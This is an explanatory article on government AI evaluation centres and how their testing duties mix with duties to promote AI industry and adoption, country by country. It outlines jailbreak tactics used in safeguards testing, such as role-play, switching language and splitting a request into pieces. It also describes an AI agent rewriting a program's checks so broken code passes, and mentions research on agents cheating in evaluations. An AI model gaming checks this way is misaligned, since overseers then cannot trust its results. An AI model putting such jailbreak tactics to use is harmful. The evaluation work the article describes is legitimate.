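# Government AI evaluation centres and their dual mandate of testing and promoting innovation

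## What government AI evaluation centres are and what a dual mandate means

A government AI evaluation centre is a public body that runs technical tests on AI models, especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such centres. Most of the centres, or the departments they answer to, also have a mandate to help AI companies grow, get more people and public offices to use AI, or put the national industry ahead of its rivals.

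A government AI evaluation centre has a dual mandate when it is expected both to test AI and to promote innovation. Its staff may test AI less rigorously, or say less about what they find, because their employer wants AI to succeed. But there is a plausible reason to combine the two roles. Officials have argued from the start that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, and that good testing earns trust.

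### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British centre's founding paper, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties" and says they do not give a pass or fail result.

The simplest kind of evaluation measures capability. For example, a tester might give a model five hundred graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology and compare its score with that of human biologists. The score will be too high if the questions were in the model's training data, and too low if their wording suits the model badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the international network NAAIMES, therefore calls for "capability elicitation", which includes adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level that the purpose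 of the test requires. This matters politically because a tester who puts little effort into elicitation can get a reassuringly low score without falsifying anything.

In a safeguards test, the tester attacks a model's protections, which are the refusals trained into it by the company that built it and the filters around it. For example, if the model refuses to give her a recipe for a nerve agent, she asks again posing as a chemistry teacher, then in Welsh, then in six harmless-looking pieces. She records how much effort it takes to get a usable answer, if she gets one at all. The result is separate from capability, since a model with a very high chemistry score may still refuse every request.

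An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. A tester might place an agent in a sealed-off copy of an office network and instruct it to repair a faulty program until the program passes its checks. The agent may repair the program, or it may rewrite the checks so that the broken program passes them. The end state looks much the same in both cases, so the tester has to read the log of the agent's steps as well as check the outcome. NAAIMES distinguishes agentic evaluations, which measure how well an agent performs, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This test has elements of both.

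Centres run some tests before a developer releases a model (pre-deployment testing) and others afterwards. Neither kind can prove a model safe. The UK government acknowledged that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities, and wrote that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" and that others would still make release decisions.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

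In 2023, developers knew far more about frontier models than any government did. The UK government wrote that the leading companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, without a common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers deciding whether to regulate therefore relied on the developers' own accounts.

Secrecy was another reason for governments to do the testing, and a harder obstacle for a private firm to overcome. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would really help an attacker, a tester has to know what works, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The British paper concluded that only governments could run such tests. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the AI policy site of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, makes a slightly weaker version of the same argument. The British also suggested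 that a state body might pass safety information between AI firms, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what the firms tell one another.

These are good reasons for the state to employ its own testers, but they don't determine which department the testers should work in or require that department to promote AI as well. The link to promotion came from a separate claim in the same founding paper, which said that by making advanced AI safer, the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain.

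### The founding, and the "first wave" study

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023. The technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October and that the government had published its functions on 2 November (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The taskforce had been researching and testing AI safety, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. Only the research and testing moved to the institute. The other work stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also housed the institute. Separate teams were therefore responsible for testing and promotion, but both reported to the same minister.

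At about the same time, the White House announced a US AI Safety Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The White House placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and the resulting network says it was established that November. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement*, the heads of the institutes pledged to work towards "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

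UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the current members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, but neither is on the 2026 list.

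In autumn 2024 Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). All three institutes were technical bodies inside government, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI without "catch-all" responsibility for AI in their country, and lacked regulatory powers. They worked on research, standards and cooperation, and safety evaluations were central to their work. The paper left out the EU AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor of general-purpose AI models, because its mandate was much broader, as Iyer (2024) explained in *From Safety to Innovation*.

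Some analysts thought the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies, and some thought they were too close to industry to be impartial. Others complained that they were too specialised and neglected fairness and bias, or national competitiveness and innovation. Iyer expected that a "second wave" of institutes, particularly in developing countries, might promote innovation alongside safety. The United States, a founding member of the first wave, did so within a year. CFG had already observed in 2024 that the EU AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre had to balance safety against driving innovation and adoption.

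### Testers, regulators, standards bodies and auditors

A regulator can force others to act on findings, while a tester can only produce them. The EU AI Office can request information from the companies that provide models and can apply sanctions under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. When the British institute finds a dangerous weakness, it can tell the developer and the government but cannot force either to act. The two roles can overlap, since the EU AI Office both evaluates and supervises models.

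A standards body writes the agreed methods that others use to build or measure things. The main international one for AI is a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, whose members include Germany, Egypt, Brazil, Canada and India, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The committee agrees on documents but does not test models. The roles overlap here too, since the American centre sits inside a standards agency and helps companies develop voluntary standards.

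Private auditors may use the same tests as a government centre, but they work for a different client. NAAIMES advises evaluators to consider business objectives when working for private firms, which is sensible for a contractor but would be strange for a public watchdog. Auditors also lack the state's classified knowledge, unless a government shares it. The UK government promised in 2023 that its institute would complement private evaluators rather than compete with them.

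### The new names of 2025 and 2026

Nearly every body in this story has changed its name since 2025.

- **February 2025:** the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- **June 2025:** the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **December 2025:** the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).
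- **May 2026:** NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 outside organisations, became the NIST AI Consortium.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by 12 October.

All of them have dropped the word "safety", but the changes differ too much to be read as a single retreat from it. DSIT said that the British name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. This focus narrows what the institute tests but adds no duty to promote innovation. The latest American change is partly one of vocabulary. President Trump signed an order in late September 2026 telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial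 Intelligence", and for now the order defines both as the same technologies, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported.

MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported that when the consortium was renamed, its members had to sign an amendment accepting a wider scope that includes innovation, adoption and the use of American-made AI. A change in a centre's duties is somewhat better evidence about its testing than a change in its name, which is only weak evidence.

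### The dual mandate, and three kinds of promotion

A dual mandate is a duty both to test AI and to promote its development or use, held by one body or by the department in charge of it. CAISSI's own instructions include both duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations for national-security risk alongside guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In Britain, the duty to promote AI belongs to the department that hosts UK AISI. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, the institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The mission does not mention growth, but in July 2026 ministers moved the institute to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector, according to the UK government's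 *Machinery of Government changes*.

"Promotion" covers several activities that are often conflated. It can mean helping AI companies, as CAISI formally began to do in June 2025, when NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. It can also mean spreading the use of AI. When the network took its new name, ministers linked public trust to adoption, and adoption to jobs, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Finally, it can mean advancing one country's industry against others', as when NIST (2026) pledged that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" within the network.

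These duties give a tester different incentives. An official who has to spread the use of AI has some reason to publish bad results, because a hospital that buys a faulty system will be slower to buy another. An official who has to help companies has some reason not to publish them, because bad results cost those companies sales. One who has to secure national advantage has a motive to judge foreign models more harshly than domestic ones. If the mandate is only to promote "innovation", it is unclear which of these duties the official has.

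### Independence and credibility

A tester is independent when it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without anyone else's control. That control could come from developers, ministers or the department that hosts the centre. Developers in Britain and America give the centres access to their models under voluntary agreements, and can presumably stop. When the UK government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", it was referring only to developers. A minister may want a particular result before an election or a summit. A host department with economic aims can influence the centre's budget, priorities and promotions without giving any orders.

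An evaluator that is free from one of these pressures can still be subject to the others. The EU AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models, so it depends less on developers' goodwill, but it is still part of a Commission that also wants European AI to flourish. A private auditor may face no pressure from ministers but still worry about losing the developer's next contract.

Credibility is the extent to which outsiders have reason to believe a centre's findings. It can differ from independence, as a case from October 2026 shows. According to a report by The Information, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the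 Commerce Department, which may well be true.

Suppose these officials approve a report which finds that an American model's safeguards hold up. Every measurement in it is correct, and nobody in the White House tried to change it. A reader in Brussels cannot tell that the testers worked freely, but she knows that the people who signed the report work for an administration committed to American leadership in AI. She therefore has less reason to believe the report than if it had come from officials more distant from the administration. Conversely, if a minister quietly removes a paragraph, the centre keeps its reputation until somebody finds the earlier draft.

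## What the mandates say, country by country

Few of these mandates are laws. Most governments set out their centre's purpose in an announcement, policy paper or web page, and they can change it the same way. The closest thing to common wording is in the agreement governments made in Seoul in 2024, under which the institutes exist to promote "the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". CFG observed that year that each country could interpret this largely as it liked. One government could read it as an instruction to find faults in AI, and another as an instruction to promote AI as long as it is safe.

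### The United States

The Commerce Department rewrote the American mandate in 2025 and relabelled it in 2026. Between those two changes, the centre's list of priorities shifted further towards promoting innovation than its official duties did.

On 1 November 2023 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an institute to lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. According to *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks and "address known impacts". It would work with universities, companies, other agencies, civil society and similar institutes abroad.

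The announcement mentioned innovation mostly in quotations from officials. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke of managing the risks of AI and harnessing its benefits. Six months later she released a strategy for the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the strategy rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practice, and support the institutions and communities working on AI safety. NIST wrote that the strategy would "facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation", but under these principles the testers had no extra work to do for innovation, because the benefits would follow if they made AI safer.

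Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, dropped this theory along with the name on 3 June 2025. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick gave CAISI six duties:

- **Guidelines and standards:** write guidance on the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
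- **National-security testing:** sign voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
- **Competition:** assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.
- **Adversaries' systems:** look for security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in them.
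- **Coordination:** develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- **Representation:** guard American technologies against burdensome foreign regulation, and help to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

Four of the six duties involve evaluating something, so Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, could welcome the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, calling it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". Carson also wanted lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority, so he had some reason to stress what had survived. But he was right that testing remained part of the mission. Under Raimondo, the Commerce Department had promised in general terms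 to evaluate the most advanced models, while under Lutnick it named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks to test for.

Lutnick also dropped any mention of authenticating AI-generated content, civil society and the "known impacts" of AI. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a slightly awkward instruction for a testing body, since testing is often how someone first demonstrates a risk. Staff don't seem to have read the instruction strictly, which could have limited them to studying dangers that were already familiar. By March 2026 CAISI had published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, a topic not closely related to the three risks on Lutnick's list.

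The best-known phrase in the statement calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, but only for "testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI. It does not cover other requests, such as lifting a tariff or approving a power station. It is still an odd description of a tester, because it defines the centre by its service to the companies whose products it tests. Lutnick went further in his own remarks and said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". This would be a clear dual mandate, since CAISI would have to enhance what it evaluates, but the phrase appears in a quotation from him and not in the list of duties.

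In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of over ninety policies for winning the international race in AI. The plan gave CAISI seventeen further tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from that December. Most of them concerned security research, national-security testing, measurement science, standards and foreign competition. But the centre was also recruiting for "uplift studies" of productivity, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These studies address a scientific question, but their results would also be useful to firms deciding whether to buy AI.

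NIST officials briefed the agency's outside advisory committee on CAISI in March 2026, and their slides listed five focus areas (NIST, 2026). The first was to "support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The others were to shape international conditions in favour of American AI, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries.

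The change across the three texts is clearest in their treatment of adoption. Adoption was not among the institute's tasks in November 2023. In June 2025, the institute's only task related to adoption was to measure how far foreign AI systems were spreading. Nine months later, the first of its five focus areas was the adoption of AI by Americans, and the second was the adoption of American AI by foreigners. Testing was the institute's main purpose in 2023 and part of most of its duties in 2025, but it was not one of the focus areas in 2026.

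CAISI was still testing models. Other slides in the same presentation described tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, rapid evaluations of new Chinese models, and attacks on AI agents. The stated goal was to lead evaluations of frontier models from the United States and abroad. CAISI also chaired a taskforce through which the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and several departments contributed expertise to such tests. A slide is not a formal instruction, and the sequence of its items may mean nothing. The list is weak evidence of how staff spent their time, but somewhat better evidence of how the centre's leaders wanted their advisers to understand its purpose.

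Later in the slides, a single project combines testing and promotion. NIST and the White House science office were about to hold roundtables on what was stopping hospitals, banks and schools from using AI, with the aim of producing a "roadmap of CAISI AI evaluation projects to lower barriers". A good test does lower a barrier when people doubt whether a product works. But if officials choose projects for their power to speed up adoption, they will tend to choose questions to which they expect a reassuring answer, even if each individual test is sound.

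### Whether the CAISSI name changed the duties

NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence lists the same six duties that Lutnick announced, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still industry's primary point of contact. The only other substantive change is that NIST twice replaced the name of its Information Technology Laboratory, the division that works with the centre on standards, with "NIST staff".

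The edits to the duties follow from President Trump's September order on vocabulary, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order, whose text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers agencies' websites and other official writing. It doesn't fully explain the centre's name, because changing only the vocabulary would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation ahead of standards. This may reflect a policy, or only a wish for an acronym close to the old one.

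The order does have a smaller effect on the centre, which now has the new term in its name. Trump wrote that the term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so the name implies a judgement about how capable these systems are, which is part of what the centre is supposed to find out. The Hindustan Times reported that Trump wanted to improve public opinion of the technology, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

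Domestic AI adoption, which was first on the centre's list of priorities in March, is still not among its official duties. The centre's priorities changed, and then its name, without any change to those duties. This was possible because its mandate rests on a secretary's statement, although bills in Congress would put the centre into law.

### The United Kingdom

Under its 2023 founding paper, the British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and exchange information with governments, companies and researchers. In the paper, much as in Raimondo's strategy, safer AI would make adoption possible.

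Economic growth was far more prominent when the institute changed its name in February 2025. DSIT, then its host department, titled the announcement "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change". The Plan for Change was the Labour government's programme. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". He also said the institute's work would not change. DSIT added a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

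The same announcement included an agreement between the government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on using AI in public services. A separate DSIT unit had negotiated the agreement, so nobody at the institute had to promote anything. But the institute's minister announced its new focus on risk alongside his partnership with a company whose models it tests. He gave growth as the reason for having the institute but did not make it one of the institute's tasks.

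The AI Security Institute's description of its work still includes no economic duty. Its website lists three kinds of technical research: monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing solutions. The solutions include safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't). The institute also works with developers, informs policymakers and shares findings with allies. It can help developers considerably by finding faults in their products. According to a 2026 commentary from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

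Marta Granados Hernández, a Google policy fellow writing for CEPA, considers London the best place for an independent appraisal of AI models, even though the institute has no enforcement powers. She trusts the institute partly because Britain has a booming AI sector. That could also be a reason for caution, since a government with a booming sector has more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

### The European Union

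The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of any centre covered here, and its promotional duties are among the broadest. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) and can evaluate the most powerful ones for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office also oversees codes of practice, which tell companies how to comply.

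The other role comes from the Commission decision that created the office in January 2024. Besides preparing to enforce the act, the office has to help speed up the development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI, which the Commission linked to Europe's competitiveness and economic growth. It also has to work with start-ups and other companies to build up innovation. The AI Act combines the two aims as well, since its purpose under Article 1 is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation.

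In its first organisation chart for the AI Office, the European Commission put regulation, safety and innovation in separate units. Officials who test models for dangerous capabilities therefore don't also have to help European start-ups find customers. But the director of the office is responsible for both kinds of work and has to decide which unit gets the next vacancy.

CFG raised a different objection in 2024, that the office wasn't really a safety institute. The Commission had designed it to apply the AI Act, and gave it the duties of a safety institute only when the international network was formed. More than a hundred days after its launch, the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist, while the British and American bodies had hired prominent researchers within about eighty days. CFG suggested that the office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave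 risk assessment to a new scientific institution. The delay in hiring suggests that testing wasn't the office's first priority in 2024, but it doesn't show that promoting innovation was the cause, since writing the rules and recruiting through the Commission are both slow.

The Commission's duty to promote innovation also differs from the American one because most frontier models come from American companies. A European official who wants to help European industry therefore usually has no domestic product to protect when she tests a model, and may even be tempted to be too strict. The incentive changes if the provider is Mistral, the leading French developer, or if thousands of European firms have built their products on the American model being tested.

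### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's institute is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but its own tasks are more technical. CFG described them as working out how to design and carry out evaluations, researching possible standards and coordinating with other countries. The institute has also published guidance for developers and other companies on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In 2025 Japan passed an AI law whose full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI. National policy therefore strongly favours AI, but the institute has no orders to increase AI sales or adoption.

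South Korea is one of the few countries with a safety institute in its legislation. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an institute that studies AI risks, evaluation methods and standards. The act's full title covers both developing AI and establishing trust in it. When the institute opened in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research institute, its director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner to companies, not a regulator, that would reduce the risks holding Korean firms back in world markets. This resembles the American idea of a point of contact, but Korean law also sets out the institute's research tasks.

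Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre in 2024. The centre works on testing, the safe design and deployment of models, and what CFG calls "content assurance", which means showing where and how AI-generated content was made. By the time of CFG's survey, Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model. According to CFG, the centre's scope also extended to adoption. Singapore treats testing as part of offering a good place to do business. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which CFG lists as the centre's parent, both regulates and develops Singapore's digital industries, and a related foundation, AI Verify, builds testing tools for companies.

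### Canada, France, India and Australia

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 inside the department for innovation, science and economic development. Researchers outside government carry out part of its programme, and the National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out another part under the government's direction. The institute aims to understand the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to reduce them. The department is responsible for promoting innovation, and the institute's money came from a much larger spending package meant mainly to give Canadian researchers and companies more computing power. The Canadian institute has the same acronym, CAISI, as its American counterpart had, which has confused many people.

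France began in 2024 with an evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. According to CFG, its tasks were research and innovation, new tests and the equipment to run them, and a regular evaluation campaign. In January 2025 the government combined the two bodies with its cybersecurity agency and a digital expertise unit in a national institute called INESIA, which has no separate legal status. INESIA works on risks to national security, technical support for regulators, and the performance and reliability of models. The national security secretariat, which deals with threats, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, which has a duty to help companies.

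India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also pays for computing power, datasets and start-ups. The institute works through a network of universities and other partners on tools and methods for safe AI, with an emphasis on Indian conditions and languages. Its work includes problems that the American and British testers do not treat as central, such as bias in Indian languages. The promotional goals belong to the mission, but the institute will presumably have to show that it contributes to the mission as a whole.

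Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and placed it in the industry department. The government wanted it to test and monitor new AI systems, share information about risks and advise the regulators who enforce existing laws. The national AI plan that followed in December aimed to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. The institute belongs to the safety part of the plan, so its mandate is closer to Britain's than to America's, even though the department that houses it exists to support industry.

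### China

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of universities, state research bodies and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CEPA counts China among the countries that have set up their own institutes since the international network began. But the association is not quite an evaluation centre like the others, because its members do the testing. Its own main work so far has been to represent Chinese expertise abroad and give foreign institutes a point of contact.

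The association's name pairs safety with development, as Chinese AI policy generally does, but we can infer little from the name about how the members would treat a bad test result. A state laboratory that builds its own models and also tests other people's has a conflict of interest, and no published mandate shows how the association would deal with it.

### The mandates compared

In the table, "own" means the duty is in the centre's mandate or its official description of itself. "Host" means the duty belongs to the department, agency or programme above the centre. The table lists assigned duties, and a centre may do more or less in practice.

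| Centre | Legal basis | Testing | Standards | Help to companies | Adoption | Competitiveness | Enforcement power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISSI) | Commerce secretary's statement | Own | Own | Own | Focus area in March 2026, not an official duty | Own | None |
| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | Government policy paper | Own | Contributes | Host, apart from fixing weaknesses | Host | Host | None |
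| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act | Own | Own, including codes of practice | Own | Own | Own | Yes |
| Japan | Government decision | Own, mainly methods | Own | Guidance; otherwise host | Host | Host | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Own | Own | Own, in its director's words | Host | Own, in its director's words | None |
| Singapore | Designation of an existing centre | Own | Host | Host | Own, according to CFG | Host | None |
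| Canada | Government announcement | Own, mainly research | Contributes | Host | Host | Host | None |
| France (INESIA) | Government decision | Own | Supports regulators | Host | Host | Host | None |
| India | Part of a government programme | Own, mainly tools | Contributes | Host | Host | Host | None |
| Australia | Government announcement | Own | Advises regulators | Host | Host | Host | None |
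| China | Association of existing bodies | Through members | Through members | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |

The United States and the EU make promotion most firmly part of the centre's own mandate. South Korea and Singapore do so to a lesser degree, and the evidence is a director's description in one case and an outside analysis in the other. In Britain, Japan, Canada, France, India and Australia, the centre mostly inherits promotion from its parent body. No country in the table has clearly kept its testers entirely separate from promotion, because even the centres with the narrowest mandates have host bodies that want more AI.

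The American and European mandates differ in kind, however. European officials have to support innovation, but they can also fine the companies concerned, which helps offset the pressure to promote the industry. The American centre has to promote innovation and has no power to issue fines. It is also the only one of these centres explicitly told to guard its country's technologies against foreign regulation. One CAISI official might test an American model for dangerous capabilities while a colleague argues in Brussels that rules for such models go too far. If the tests found such capabilities, the results would strengthen the case for the rules.

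It makes some difference whether a centre has its own promotional duty or inherits one. Suppose a minister asks for a favourable report in time for a trade mission. The head of UK AISI can reply that the institute's mission is to explain risks to governments, and that trade is another body's responsibility. The head of CAISI has a weaker answer, since representing American interests abroad is one of the centre's six duties. A written mission gives an official grounds to refuse, but it doesn't stop the minister from asking again or choosing a different head.

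## Who hosts, funds and directs the centres

A minister can usually replace the head of an evaluation centre because the centre belongs to the minister's department or to an agency under it. The host department or agency can affect the testing without changing any results, because it appoints and dismisses the director, has a say in the budget, controls who sees the findings and who has to approve them, and decides whom the centre may hire.

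The power to dismiss a director works mostly by making her anticipate dismissal. For example, a team may find that a popular domestic model is good at breaking into hospital networks. The director can send the report to the minister now or ask for another month of checks. If her predecessor lost the job after annoying the minister, she will be more inclined to wait, and she may sincerely believe that the checks are needed. Nobody has ordered the delay, and an outsider who later reads the report will assume the extra month was just careful work.

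A small budget can weaken a centre's findings even if its staff aren't afraid to report what they find. Drawing out a model's full capabilities, known as elicitation, takes staff time and computing power, and testers who are short of both will tend to underestimate what the model can do. The centre's reporting line determines which officials can ask for changes to a draft, and those officials may have other goals, such as a trade deal. Staffing is a problem for every centre because many of the people who can test frontier models learned how at a company that builds them, and they may have friends there or hope to go back.

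### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but he held the post for only four days.

Accounts differ on who removed Burns. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk, summarising the same reporting, wrote that the White House acted after realising he had worked there.

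Commerce presented the change as its own decision. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had selected someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, which implies that he had already joined, but the published version no longer says this. The Post's account gives a reason for the change and Commerce's does not, but both could be true, since a department can formally withdraw an appointment that the White House wants withdrawn.

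Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had declined the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The administration seems to have objected to Burns's former company in particular rather than to hiring from AI companies in general. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. There is still a respectable argument against appointing someone like Burns. He would have been in charge of testing models made by his former colleagues and their competitors, and the competitors might have doubted his fairness.

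The episode is therefore strong evidence that the White House can remove a director quickly, but it does little to show that promoting AI weakens testing. If CAISI's staff learned anything from it, they probably learned to be careful about praising Anthropic. That could make them too harsh on one American developer, whereas critics of the dual mandate usually worry that testers will be too lenient on all of them.

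### Chris Fall and the vacancy

Commerce named Chris Fall as director the day Burns left. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He had most recently been senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

His time in the job showed how little influence a director can have. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks on national-security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and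 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. CAISI seems to have done its testing only days before the block, and the results seem to have had little influence. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included Commerce but not CAISI.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Commerce gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's April statement, which Mitchell quotes, had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The official may still be right, but that statement was an obvious place to mention that the appointment was temporary.

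Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director three weeks after he was sworn in as director of NIST, the agency that houses it. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The centre still had none on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

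Raman therefore runs both the testing centre and NIST, its immediate host. A separate director who thought that NIST was burying a finding could object, and her resignation would attract press coverage. That check is largely lost when one person holds both jobs. The arrangement may have one advantage, since the head of NIST can probably reach the commerce secretary more easily than the head of a small unit can. But he also has the rest of NIST to run, and an acting director is in a weak position to plan two years of testing or to persuade a good researcher to turn down a job at OpenAI.

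### The line to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the Associated Press did not name the office.

Under the White House's October plan, three senior officials were to leave the centre and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official cited by CNA, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If this is right, the White House has helped run CAISSI since about the time of Burns's removal. The official had some reason to give this account, because a White House official was blaming Commerce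 for poor coordination.

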